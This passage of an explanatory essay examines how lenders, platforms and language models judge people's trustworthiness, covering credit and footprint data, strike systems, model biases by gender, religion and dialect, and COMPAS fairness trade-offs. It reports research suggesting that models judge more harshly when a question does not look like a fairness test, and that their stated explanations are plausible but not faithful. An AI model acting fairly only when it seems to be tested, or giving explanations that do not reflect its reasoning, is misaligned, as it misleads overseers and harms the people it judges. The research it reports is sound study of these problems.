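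Duarte and colleagues had 25 online workers rate each borrower's photograph for trustworthiness, without any financial information, and followed 3,291 loans. In any given month, borrowers in roughly the most trustworthy-looking quarter were 33% less likely than the others to default. The difference remained about as large after the researchers accounted for attractiveness, demographics and credit history. Lenders also favoured trustworthy-looking borrowers, who could offer an interest rate 1.82 percentage points lower and have the same chance of getting a loan.

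As with the MBA graduates' portraits, the evidence that the ratings predict outcomes is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Borrowers chose their own pictures, and the raters could see clothes and surroundings as well as faces. Duarte and colleagues suggest that people with a lot to lose may show it in how they dress, in which case the raters were partly detecting wealth.

The wording of a loan request can help predict default, but it may reflect a borrower's circumstances rather than their character. Netzer and colleagues trained models on 19,446 funded loan requests, 35% of which ended in default. "Reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in requests for loans that borrowers repaid, and "god" was twice as likely to appear in those that ended in default. Defaulters also pleaded for help more, mentioned family more, and wrote in a style that earlier research had linked to extraverts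 and liars. The researchers say they aren't claiming that these borrowers set out to deceive, and suggest that the style may reflect doubts about being able to repay. Many of the other words associated with default, such as "divorce", "child support" and "payday loan", describe trouble that could happen to an honest person.

A digital footprint consists of the traces people leave just by visiting a website. Berg and colleagues studied 270,399 purchases from a German furniture shop that billed customers after delivery. They used ten simple variables to predict default, including the customer's type of device, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped their email address. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default. Those who came from a price-comparison site defaulted about half as often as those who had clicked on a search advertisement. In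 their 2018 paper, the researchers described the footprint as equalling or exceeding the credit bureau score as a predictor of default, but in the published version (2020) they claimed only that it matches the score.

Berg and colleagues interpret some of these variables as proxies for "character and reputation", on the theory that people who compare prices are less impulsive. That may be right, but someone with a common name may have a number in their email address because others had taken the plain version. The shop can use the correlation without knowing which explanation is true, but it would need to know before calling a customer irresponsible.

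A psychometric test comes closest to measuring willingness to repay directly. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab sells lenders a test with questions on personality, intelligence and integrity, and its developers intended the integrity questions to capture this willingness. Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte, who worked with the company, reported results equivalent to an AUC of 60% to 70% in *Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru* (2013).

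*Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information* (Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, 2016) reports the first study of the test by outsiders, which covered 1,993 small-business owners who applied to a Peruvian bank. Among applicants with a credit history whom the bank's usual model approved, 14.5% of those who passed the test fell more than 90 days behind within a year, compared with 23.1% of those who failed. Among approved applicants without a credit history, 20.7% of those who passed and 20.0% of those who failed fell that far behind. The test helped the bank judge the applicants it already knew most about, but there was no sign that it helped with people like Rafiq.

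It is unclear whether even the good result reflects integrity, because the score combines all three parts of the test. The company had also recalculated the scores with a model adjusted to this bank's data, so the scores may have been based partly on the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

### The missing-outcome problem

If a lender wrongly refuses Rafiq a loan, it will never find out that he would have repaid it. Such errors also affect the next model, because developers train it on the records of people who got loans. A lender that has always refused people with empty credit files will have no repayment data from which to learn that it should stop.

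The accuracy figures from Prosper likewise cover only the requests that lenders funded, about 9% of those in Iyer and colleagues' data and 16% in Netzer and colleagues'. Netzer and colleagues' model would have funded 21,631 of the 103,033 requests that lenders turned down, but nobody can check whether those applicants would have repaid. Refused applicants may resemble accepted ones in the data and still be riskier, if lenders turned them down for a reason not recorded there.

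Statisticians can try to correct for this by modelling who gets accepted. Iyer and colleagues could do so for their estimate of how much of the exact credit score lenders inferred, because they also had scores for refused applicants. The estimate fell from 39% to 33%. Repayment can't be checked this way, so corrections for it rest on assumptions about people who never received loans.

The alternative is to lend to some of the applicants a model would refuse. The Peruvian bank did this in part, by approving anyone who passed either its usual model or the psychometric test, and so learned what happened to 158 applicants whom its model alone would have refused. Among those with a credit history, 43.7% fell more than 90 days behind within a year, compared with 19.3% of those the model had approved. This suggests that the bank's old refusals had mostly been sensible, at least for this group.

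Arráiz and colleagues also conclude that the bank could use the test to lend to refused applicants who had no credit history without taking extra risk. But the study included only 16 such people, and their rate of serious arrears could plausibly have been anywhere from 26 percentage points lower than that of approved applicants to 18 points higher. The 209 people who failed both screens got no loan, so the pilot produced no repayment data on them.

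Lending at random to rejected applicants can show how they fare with a loan, which ordinary records can't. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) worked with a South African lender that approved some rejected applicants at random from those close to its cut-off. The loans cost about 200% a year, yet the applicants approved this way were better off on average than those still refused. There was also some evidence that the lender made money, so the refusals had apparently been hurting both sides.

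The cost can be modest. Suppose a lender gives $500 each to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and a quarter of them default after repaying a quarter of the money. The lender loses $37,500 before counting interest, and learns the group's default rate to within about four percentage points. Borrowers who default are also left with a debt and a worse record, so lenders have good reason to keep the loans small and leave out people who clearly can't afford them.

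### From a judgement of a post to a judgement of a person

When a moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, most of the evidence is usually in the post. Deciding whether its author is an abuser, a fraudster or a bot requires evidence about other conduct, and often a prediction. For example, a history teacher who uploads a Nazi poster for a lesson may have broken a rule on symbols, but that doesn't show that the teacher is an extremist.

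Strike systems turn decisions about posts into decisions about accounts. YouTube, for example, closes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Counting repeated violations is fairer than closing an account over one post, and it fits the lesson from Epstein's work that several acts reveal more about a person than a single act does. But the number of mistaken strikes grows with the number of posts. Suppose a platform with that rule wrongly penalises one in every 1,000 harmless posts. Someone who posts ten harmless things a day has about a 6% chance of losing the account within 90 days, and someone who posts once a week has less than one chance in a million. If the errors cluster, for instance because the software misclassifies posts in a particular dialect, the risk to some people is much higher. A platform could reduce the extra risk to frequent posters by measuring strikes as a share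 of posts.

Platforms can also combine strikes with an account's age, its links to suspended accounts and reports from other users. A model then uses these to produce a trust score for the user, such as the probability that the account is fake. Reports reflect the user's reputation, and a group that dislikes someone can file hundreds in an afternoon.

In August 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was scoring users' trustworthiness from zero to one to deal with malicious reports. Some people had been reporting news stories as false simply because they disagreed with them. If fact-checkers confirmed that the stories someone reported were false, Facebook gave that person's later reports more weight. The company denied that it had a single reputation score for each user.

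If the company's description is right, the rating was a useful measure of one narrow trait, how reliably a person flags false news. This trait is local in Doris's sense, so someone could score well and still cheat buyers on Facebook's marketplace. The name is dangerous because another team that finds a database column labelled "trustworthiness" may use it to decide who can sell things.

In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how Airbnb scored guests for risk. Its complaint cited a patent, which Airbnb had obtained by buying a background-check firm, for software that would estimate people's trustworthiness from online material. The software would assess traits including conscientiousness, narcissism and psychopathy. A patent shows what a company might build, so it is weak evidence of what Airbnb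 actually did, but the complaint was right that people couldn't find out whether Airbnb assessed them this way.

Airbnb's later system for preventing parties shows that a platform can manage risk without inferring any such traits. The system predicts the risk of a single booking and limits that booking. It considers the guest's reviews and time on the site, the length of the stay, the distance from home and whether the booking is for a weekend. A guest who is blocked from booking a whole house can still book a private room or a hotel. By Airbnb's own figures, unauthorised parties fell by 35% where it tested the system in Australia.

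### Accounts suspended by mistake

In May 2025 Pinterest admitted that an internal error had caused it to wrongly deactivate accounts. In June, after administrators complained of mass suspensions, Meta said that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups. In July the BBC reported that Meta had accused some Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, then restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. Many users blamed AI moderation, though the companies' statements didn't confirm that.

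One bad update to an automated system can misjudge thousands of people on the same morning, whereas loan officers with poor judgement each make their own errors. Suspensions may also spread to a person's linked accounts, so that a mistake about one photograph makes them lose their messages, customers and contacts elsewhere. An accusation of child abuse can harm someone even if the platform withdraws it a month later. A notice that a particular image is under review would do less damage than one that implies a crime.

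Suspension also creates a missing-outcome problem, because a suspended user has no chance to show that they would have behaved well. The marketplace that froze Hollis's $2,300 could avoid this by holding the payment for each camera until the buyer confirmed delivery. That would protect buyers, and the marketplace would soon learn whether she was a fraudster or had just moved house.

### When the scores help and when they mislead

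The best argument for using new kinds of data is that without them many people are refused automatically. In Berg and colleagues' data, the digital footprint predicted default about as well for customers with no bureau score as for the rest. Rafiq has eighteen months of rent payments, and ignoring them out of caution would hurt him.

Honest users also need protection from dishonest ones, because reliable borrowers pay for the defaults of others when lenders know little about who they are lending to. Correia, Martins and Waikel (2025), in *Consumer Credit without Collateral Regulation or Intermediaries*, studied an informal online credit market where default was common and the average lender lost money. Loans were more likely to be made, and to be repaid, when lenders could more easily find out about borrowers.

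But a signal may work because it stands in for something else. Berg and colleagues found that the gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between a median credit score and one at the 80th percentile. They attribute this to income, since owning an iPhone is one of the best predictors of being well off. Photographs can bring race into lending decisions. *What's in a Picture?* (Pope and Sydnor, 2009) found that loan requests on Prosper with a Black person in the picture were 25% to 35% less likely to get funding than those of white people with similar credit profiles.

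People also learn what the signals are. Netzer and colleagues doubted that borrowers would game their findings, because people choose pronouns and tenses largely without thinking and find them hard to change. A language model can now change them in seconds. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2024, updated January 2026), Cong, Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite old Prosper loan requests and simulated how lenders would respond. The requests became more alike and less informative. If lenders didn't change how they judged requests, the share of bad borrowers who got loans more than doubled, rising by 8.31 percentage points, and lenders' returns fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When lenders relied more on financial facts, returns recovered to 20.6%.

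The simulation used loans from 2007 and 2008, and Prosper has since dropped borrowers' stories. Still, the results suggest that signals that are easy to fake will lose much of their value, while a long record of paying rent should keep more of its value. If lenders penalise typing errors and late-night shopping, everyone, including honest borrowers, has a reason to watch how they behave online.

Finally, a score can mislead when an institution uses it for a new purpose. A furniture shop's footprint model predicts whether customers will pay a bill due in 14 days, but Rafiq's van loan may last for years. Employers move further from the original purpose when they check applicants' credit reports as evidence of character. Findings conflict on whether conscientious people have higher credit scores. Netzer and colleagues cite a study that found they had lower scores, while Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues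 (2012) found they had higher ones. In the 2012 study, credit scores were related to employees' job performance but did not predict misconduct, which an employer would most want to predict before hiring Graham, the cinema cashier with two defaults, to run another till.

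## How language models judge whether someone can be trusted

Credit and fraud scores come from formulas fitted to past cases, so each is at least meant to predict a particular outcome. A manager can instead paste the employment history of Graham, the cinema cashier, into a general-purpose language model and ask whether Graham can be trusted with a till.

The model's developers trained it on a huge amount of text, which includes research on theft but also crime novels and a good deal of prejudice, and then trained it further to give answers that people find helpful. They never trained it to predict which cashiers steal. Unlike a credit formula, which gives a missed payment the same weight in every file, the model has no fixed criteria, so nobody can look up how much weight it will give to Graham's two defaults.

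It can also give a fluent reason for either answer. It might write that the defaults "suggest a pattern of unmet obligations", or that six years of handling cash "demonstrate dependability". The reason may not describe what produced the verdict. In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) had models explain their predictions of who would be rearrested. They warn readers to treat the explanations as plausible, not faithful. The models' stated confidence didn't track their accuracy either.

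A language model's probabilities can be misleading even when its rankings are useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared two older models' probabilities with actual outcomes across 31 datasets. In the median dataset, GPT-4o mini's probabilities were off by about 24 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 17. Such a model might correctly rank one person as a higher risk than another and still be badly wrong about how risky either is.

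Newer models are better at some of this. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put risks into words, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for matching its words to the likelihood of an event, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying how uncertain an estimate was. The moderator who reads that Hollis's camera sales are "consistent with deceptive intent" needs to know both how likely deception is and how uncertain that estimate is.

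### An experiment with 144 invented people

Lerman and Dover tested whether language models respond to competence, benevolence and integrity as people do. Each description presented a person as high or low on each trait and gave their gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), for a total of 144 combinations. The person was a senior manager, a friend who needed a business loan, a friend starting a non-profit, a trip instructor or a babysitter.

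Five models from OpenAI and Google answered every combination 12 times in each of the five scenarios, for 43,200 simulations in total. In each simulation, the model first commented on the person, then gave a number, such as a loan amount or how many hours to leave a child with the babysitter. For the manager, it rated four statements about trust instead of giving a number. Finally, it filled in a 17-item questionnaire on the person's competence, benevolence and integrity. Lerman and Dover also recruited 1,000 people online, about 200 for each scenario, and each judged one description.

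This table shows how strongly the ratings of each trait correlated with the trust decision. The ranges cover the five models.

| Scenario | Competence: models | Competence: people | Benevolence: models | Benevolence: people | Integrity: models | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.11 |
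| Donation | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Trip instructor | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

Both models and people mostly placed more trust in someone with better traits. The models' answers usually depended more closely on the traits than people's did, especially when money was involved. In the babysitter scenario, the traits and demographics together explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5's answers but only 21% of the variation in people's.

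Lerman and Dover describe the models as more rigid than people. That may be true, but their comparison is biased towards that conclusion. Each model's figures come from one system answering repeatedly, while the human figures come from 200 strangers with different ideas of what a normal business loan is. A single person who responded to all 144 descriptions might look nearly as rigid as GPT-5.

The models also showed a weaker halo effect than people did, meaning that a good impression of one trait did less to improve their impression of others. The experiment assigned traits independently, so a kind person was no more likely than anyone else to be honest. People's ratings of benevolence and integrity nevertheless correlated at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the scenario, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.73. When judging babysitters and trip instructors, though, GPT-4o mini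 linked competence to integrity at least as strongly as people did.

Judging each trait separately could help an employer, who might otherwise mistake a charming applicant for an honest one. But the halo effect isn't always an error. Real people who lie to clients probably do care less about those clients' welfare. If so, the participants may have been applying a sensible rule to an artificial population where it didn't hold.

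### Five thousand dollars for being a man

With the trait ratings held equal, all five models offered larger loans to men than to women. The difference ranged from $1,900 to $7,700 and averaged about $5,000. In GPT-5's answers, being a man had about the same effect as an extra half-point for integrity on a five-point scale, and being 60 instead of 20 had a larger effect than two extra points.

The models' offers also varied with applicants' religion. The estimated advantage for Jewish applicants over Christian ones ranged from about $1,700 to $13,900, and two of the models offered Muslim applicants $5,000 to $6,000 less than Christians. Demographic effects were small or absent in the manager and babysitter scenarios, so testing a model on one kind of decision may reveal little about how it makes another.

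Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' demographic biases are stronger than people's. For gender, the evidence shows only that the models' bias was more systematic, not that it was larger. People offered men $4,270 less than women on average, but with only 201 participants, that estimate is consistent with no bias or with a sizeable bias in either direction.

They also acknowledge that different wording might have changed the results, and that getting each model's decision and trait ratings in the same conversation could have inflated the correlations between the two. They used several versions of Google's models, so the figures for different scenarios don't always come from the same version.

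### Why consistency is not accuracy

Like a test score, a model's verdict can be reliable without being valid. Simple arithmetic shows what its consistency is worth:

average squared error = (systematic error)² + random variance

Suppose the right loan for an applicant is $20,000. A model offers her $15,000 every time. Human lenders' offers average $20,000, with a standard deviation of $8,000. The typical error is $5,000 for the model and $8,000 for a single lender, so the model is better for any one decision. But the average of four independent lenders' offers would typically be off by $4,000, while the average of four runs of the model would still be off by $5,000.

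Consistency can therefore be useful, but it is not evidence that the systematic error is small. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work, two smaller models gave fairly consistent answers that were often wrong in content, whereas GPT-5.4 lost points mainly because its answers varied.

Models that look consistent on tidy descriptions may also be much less consistent on real files. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires from 1,584 households that had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. Two language models compared the households in pairs, choosing which should get the more intensive help, and the researchers combined each model's choices into a ranking. When they repeated the process, the correlation between a model's first and second rankings was as low as 0.03, meaning the first ranking barely predicted the second,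 and no higher than 0.48.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the same answer could move a household up the rankings in one run and down in the next, as living in a car did for one model. The rankings also had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores, although those scores have problems of their own and poorly predicted which families and young people received housing.

To keep the records private, the researchers could only use small models that ran on their own computers. They also tested larger models on ten publicly available pairs of households, and these mostly made the same choice each time they saw a given pair, so the instability may be much smaller in current systems. Part of the instability probably comes from the prompt, which asked which household to prioritise without saying whether that meant the one that was worst off or the one that would benefit most. This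 left the models without a clear rule to apply consistently.

Conventional formulas also have this problem to some extent, although an agency can keep a formula unchanged once it has chosen one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and points out that many equally accurate models can give the same prisoner different predictions. It proposes a "lowest-risk policy" for such cases to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt.

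### Predicting who will be rearrested

Judgments about real defendants, unlike those about invented borrowers, can be checked against police data on what happened next. Mallari and colleagues gave three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo) the same short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants that Dressel and Farid had given to lay people. None of the models was more accurate than the lay people's majority vote. The best came close to the accuracy of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, but only when the description included the defendant's race.

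All three models predicted reoffending too often. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, and both COMPAS and the lay people predicted close to that rate, while every model predicted a much higher one. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. The models' answers matched the lay people's in 83% to 87% of cases but COMPAS's in only 60% to 67%, so the models seem to have learned something like the public's idea of who reoffends.

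Mallari and colleagues then attached a photograph to each description. The models generally predicted less reoffending and became more accurate, whether the image matched the defendant's demographics, showed a random face or was just a blank placeholder. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an image changed the predictions. However, only the photograph experiments also included an instruction telling the models that they were judges, which the researchers added because GPT-4o usually refused to answer when the prompt included a photograph. This instruction may have caused some or all of the change, but neither it nor a blank placeholder reveals anything about the defendant.

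In a later test, Chun and colleagues asked models to predict which of 1,412 young Americans in a national survey would be rearrested within three years. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old, were right in 34% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Always answering "no" would have been more accurate than any of them, since 72% of the young people were not rearrested. Claude Haiku 3.5 got its 71% by doing this. Chun and colleagues also had smaller models argue as prosecutor and defence before a third acting as judge, which produced long transcripts but was hardly more accurate than the best simple prompts.

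Today's models are far more capable and may not do as badly, but better reasoning can't recover information that a file doesn't contain. The best conventional method in Chun and colleagues' comparison reached only 76%, and a formula using just age and prior convictions had already matched COMPAS on the Florida data. Similarly, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing useful to the defendants' recorded characteristics, which predicted very little.

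The more promising use is to extract new information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure features of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility, and found that these measures could predict reoffending strongly, while ordinary records did not. The AI only measured the text, and the researchers tested the measurements against actual outcomes. Prisoners would probably write differently if they knew that software was reading their messages for this purpose.

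An institution with good records can also ask a language model to write the code for a conventional risk formula. The formula uses fixed criteria to predict a specified outcome, but the language model may choose the wrong outcome. For example, an agency that investigates reports of child neglect may want to know which children would come to harm if it did nothing. Some children in its records stayed safe because it stepped in, so a formula trained on all the agency's records would rate similar children as low-risk.

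Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models on problems of this kind. Without guidance, the five newest wrote code that dealt with the problem in 78% of employment cases, 23% of child-welfare cases and 2% of healthcare cases. Some answers described the problem correctly but ignored it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the method, the success rate across all 11 models was 99% to 100%. The five newest nearly always succeeded when given just a plain description of how past decisions had affected outcomes. The models were therefore able to deal with the problem, but often would not have done so for an analyst who didn't know about it.

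### Labels, names and dialect

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 70 scenarios in which a model had to make a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They changed only the person's age, gender and race. Without any correction, Claude 2 tended to favour women and people who weren't white, and to disfavour older people. Race and gender generally had smaller effects when a name implied them than when the prompt stated them.

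Adding instructions, for instance that discrimination is illegal and that the model must ignore protected characteristics, greatly reduced the differences. Mallari and colleagues tried such an instruction on their three models. It mostly helped or did no harm with GPT-4o, but it made Llama predict far fewer reoffenders and lowered its accuracy, so an instruction that works for one model needs to be tested again on others.

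A model can also respond to group membership that nobody has mentioned. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, some with the same meaning, and asked about the writers. The models associated the writers of African American English with traits such as laziness and ignorance, and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 69% of defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English. The same models gave much more favourable answers when asked explicitly about Black people.

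The study provides direct evidence about character judgements. If software scores Denise's honesty from her choice of words, it may partly be scoring where she grew up. A test that only swaps the label "Black" for "white" would miss that. However, the models in the study are old, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current ones.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether fairness in newer models depends on explicit labels. They gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas, first with no demographic details, then with a label such as "Hispanic woman", and then with a logic puzzle the model had to solve to learn the same facts. Replacing the label with the puzzle made models 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a decision that harmed the person. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers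 counted only puzzles the model had solved correctly.

Shafiei and colleagues argue that models have learned to behave well when a question looks like a fairness test. The results only partly fit that explanation. Men and white people also fared worse in the puzzle version, so the change looks more like general harshness towards whoever the dilemma described than prejudice against particular groups. Working through a puzzle might cause that harshness for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises a fairness test. GPT-4o and two other models instead shifted in the person's favour, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed only modestly. Still, finding no bias in labelled cases is weak evidence that a model will judge real files fairly, because names, addresses and turns of phrase in those files can signal a person's group without a label.

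### Judging a person and applying a rule

Character judgements ought to depend on what someone has done. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models a story about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate returns the iPad, and in the other the classmate breaks it. Lucia does the same thing in both, but the models rated her as more moral and trustworthy when the classmate broke the iPad, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People in an earlier experiment showed the same "virtuous victim" effect, at 0.5 points.

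Prestige mostly affected the models less than it affects people. In a discrimination case, they made a prestigious company pay between 1.6 and about 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in research on human decisions. An expert witness's university made little difference. The comparison with people is rough because Liu averaged only ten answers per version and the human figures came from other studies with different stories. Individual answers also varied widely, with ratings of how likely a death sentence should be ranging from 3 to 9 out of 10.

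Models seem to do better when a rule settles the question. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal issue was whether a general who supplied troops could be guilty if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards their crimes. Some versions of the case included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that undermined it. The general's character also varied. In some versions he deeply regretted the war's violence and went on to help lead a reconciliation commission, and in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

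GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the general's personality made no significant difference to its decisions. The judges were influenced more by his personality than by the precedent. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Law students behaved much more like GPT-4o than the judges, and tests of many other models largely confirmed the result.

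This counts in the model's favour if judges should apply the law as it stands. Posner and Saran are more cautious, since few people would want law students on the bench, and judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule. But the model succeeded because the question allowed it to ignore the general's character. A parole board deciding whether to release Tyrone Charles, who apologised for an armed robbery three decades earlier, may have to consider his character.

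Posner and Saran also tried instructing GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, but the remorseful general still fared no better than the unremorseful one. The instruction did weaken the influence of precedent, which made the model worse at applying the rule.

A language model could reasonably check whether an applicant has the required licence, or whether a seller's listing breaks a written policy, because a reviewer can compare the answer with the rule. A reviewer has no such rule for checking a model's answer about whether someone is honest.

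### What invented people cannot show

The friend who wants a loan in Lerman and Dover's experiment is fictional and described in one paragraph. If GPT-5 would lend him $20,000 and a participant would lend him $8,000, there is no repayment record to show which amount was more accurate. Researchers can test whether a model's judgment changes with the person's gender, stays the same when the question is repeated, or resembles people's judgments. A model that fails these tests is probably unfit to judge applicants, but it could pass them all and still be wrong about most applicants.

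Studies that use invented descriptions also leave out the hardest step, which is judging a person's integrity from evidence. The descriptions state or imply that someone has high or low integrity, and the studies measure what the model does with that information. An employer first has to infer a candidate's integrity from sources such as an interview.

Real files help only partly, because the Florida data record arrests and the St. Louis data record who received housing, not character. A closer test would use people whose later conduct somebody has checked, give the model only what was known beforehand, and make sure the outcome wasn't in its training data. The marketplace that froze Hollis's account could run such a test cheaply by hiding the model's verdicts from moderators, holding payments until delivery, and counting how many of the sellers the model had judged deceptive sent the goods.

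## Equal treatment and the claim to be judged as an individual

Suppose the marketplace runs that test and finds that the model is right about most sellers. Hollis could still object that it makes more mistakes about some groups of sellers than others. She could also object that nobody should judge her by how other sellers have behaved, however accurate the model is. Better engineering might resolve the first objection, but it would not resolve the second.

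### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016, Angwin and colleagues concluded that it was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the figures behind that conclusion. It treats any score above "low" as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person will reoffend within two years.

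| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues objected to COMPAS because it wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and missed far more of the white defendants who went on to reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with figures that were also accurate. About six in ten flagged people reoffended whatever their race, so the company argued that a flag meant much the same for both groups.

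Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that was possible. One equation links four quantities within any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
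- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

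A tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people will have different false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ, even without any prejudice in the calculation. If the base rate in the first group is 50%, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. Because 60% of its flags are right, it also flags about 217 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%. If the base rate in the second group is 40%, the tool flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of about 29%.

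Closing the gap by lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29%, while keeping 60% of its flags correct, would require the tool to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Alternatively, the tool could have the same two error rates in both groups, but then 69% of flags would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second. A parole board that knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the prisoner's group.

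Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
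- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*(1 − *y* + *x*). If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, this equation allows only one value of *p*, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

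Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold, even approximately, unless the groups are close to one of those two special cases. Their theorem covers human estimates too, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimate wouldn't avoid the problem.

### Which errors matter

The theorems show that some imbalance is unavoidable when base rates differ, but they don't show that the imbalance in Broward County was as small as it could have been, so they don't prove that COMPAS is fair. The base rates also measure arrests rather than offenses. If 60% of each group reoffended, but police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the measured rates would be 51% and 39%. Nobody knows how much of the observed difference arises this way. A tool could satisfy Northpointe's test on arrests and still exaggerate how much more often one group offends.

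*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data had a fault as well. The journalists had put the dataset together in a way that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it gives little reason to doubt the racial gap in errors. But the flags look less reliable, because with the corrected reoffending rate and ProPublica's published error rates, only about 52% of flagged defendants would have reoffended, instead of 61%.

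How much an unequal false positive rate matters depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. With a maximum of three years and a minimum of one, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants. If a flag instead led to job training, as the developers of Louisiana's TIGER score intended, the same errors would mostly waste training places.

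False positive rates are also a flawed measure of fairness. If police arrested several hundred more harmless people from one group, most of them would get low scores and the group's false positive rate would fall, even though nobody already in the data would be better off. An agency should therefore publish both sets of figures and not adopt either as its only target. It can also reduce the harm to wrongly flagged people in every group, for example by requiring a weekly phone call instead of keeping someone in a cell.

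COMPAS had a clearer fault in how it treated women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same rating indicated a lower risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. That version would probably have made women's scores more accurate, but by giving more weight to sex, which no defendant chose. Someone who wants to be judged as an individual might object to that.

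### The argument from individuality

The second complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. People have a right to be treated as individuals, not merely as members of a group.
2. Treating someone as an individual means judging them by facts about them, not by facts about other people.
3. A risk score judges someone by how other people with similar records have behaved.
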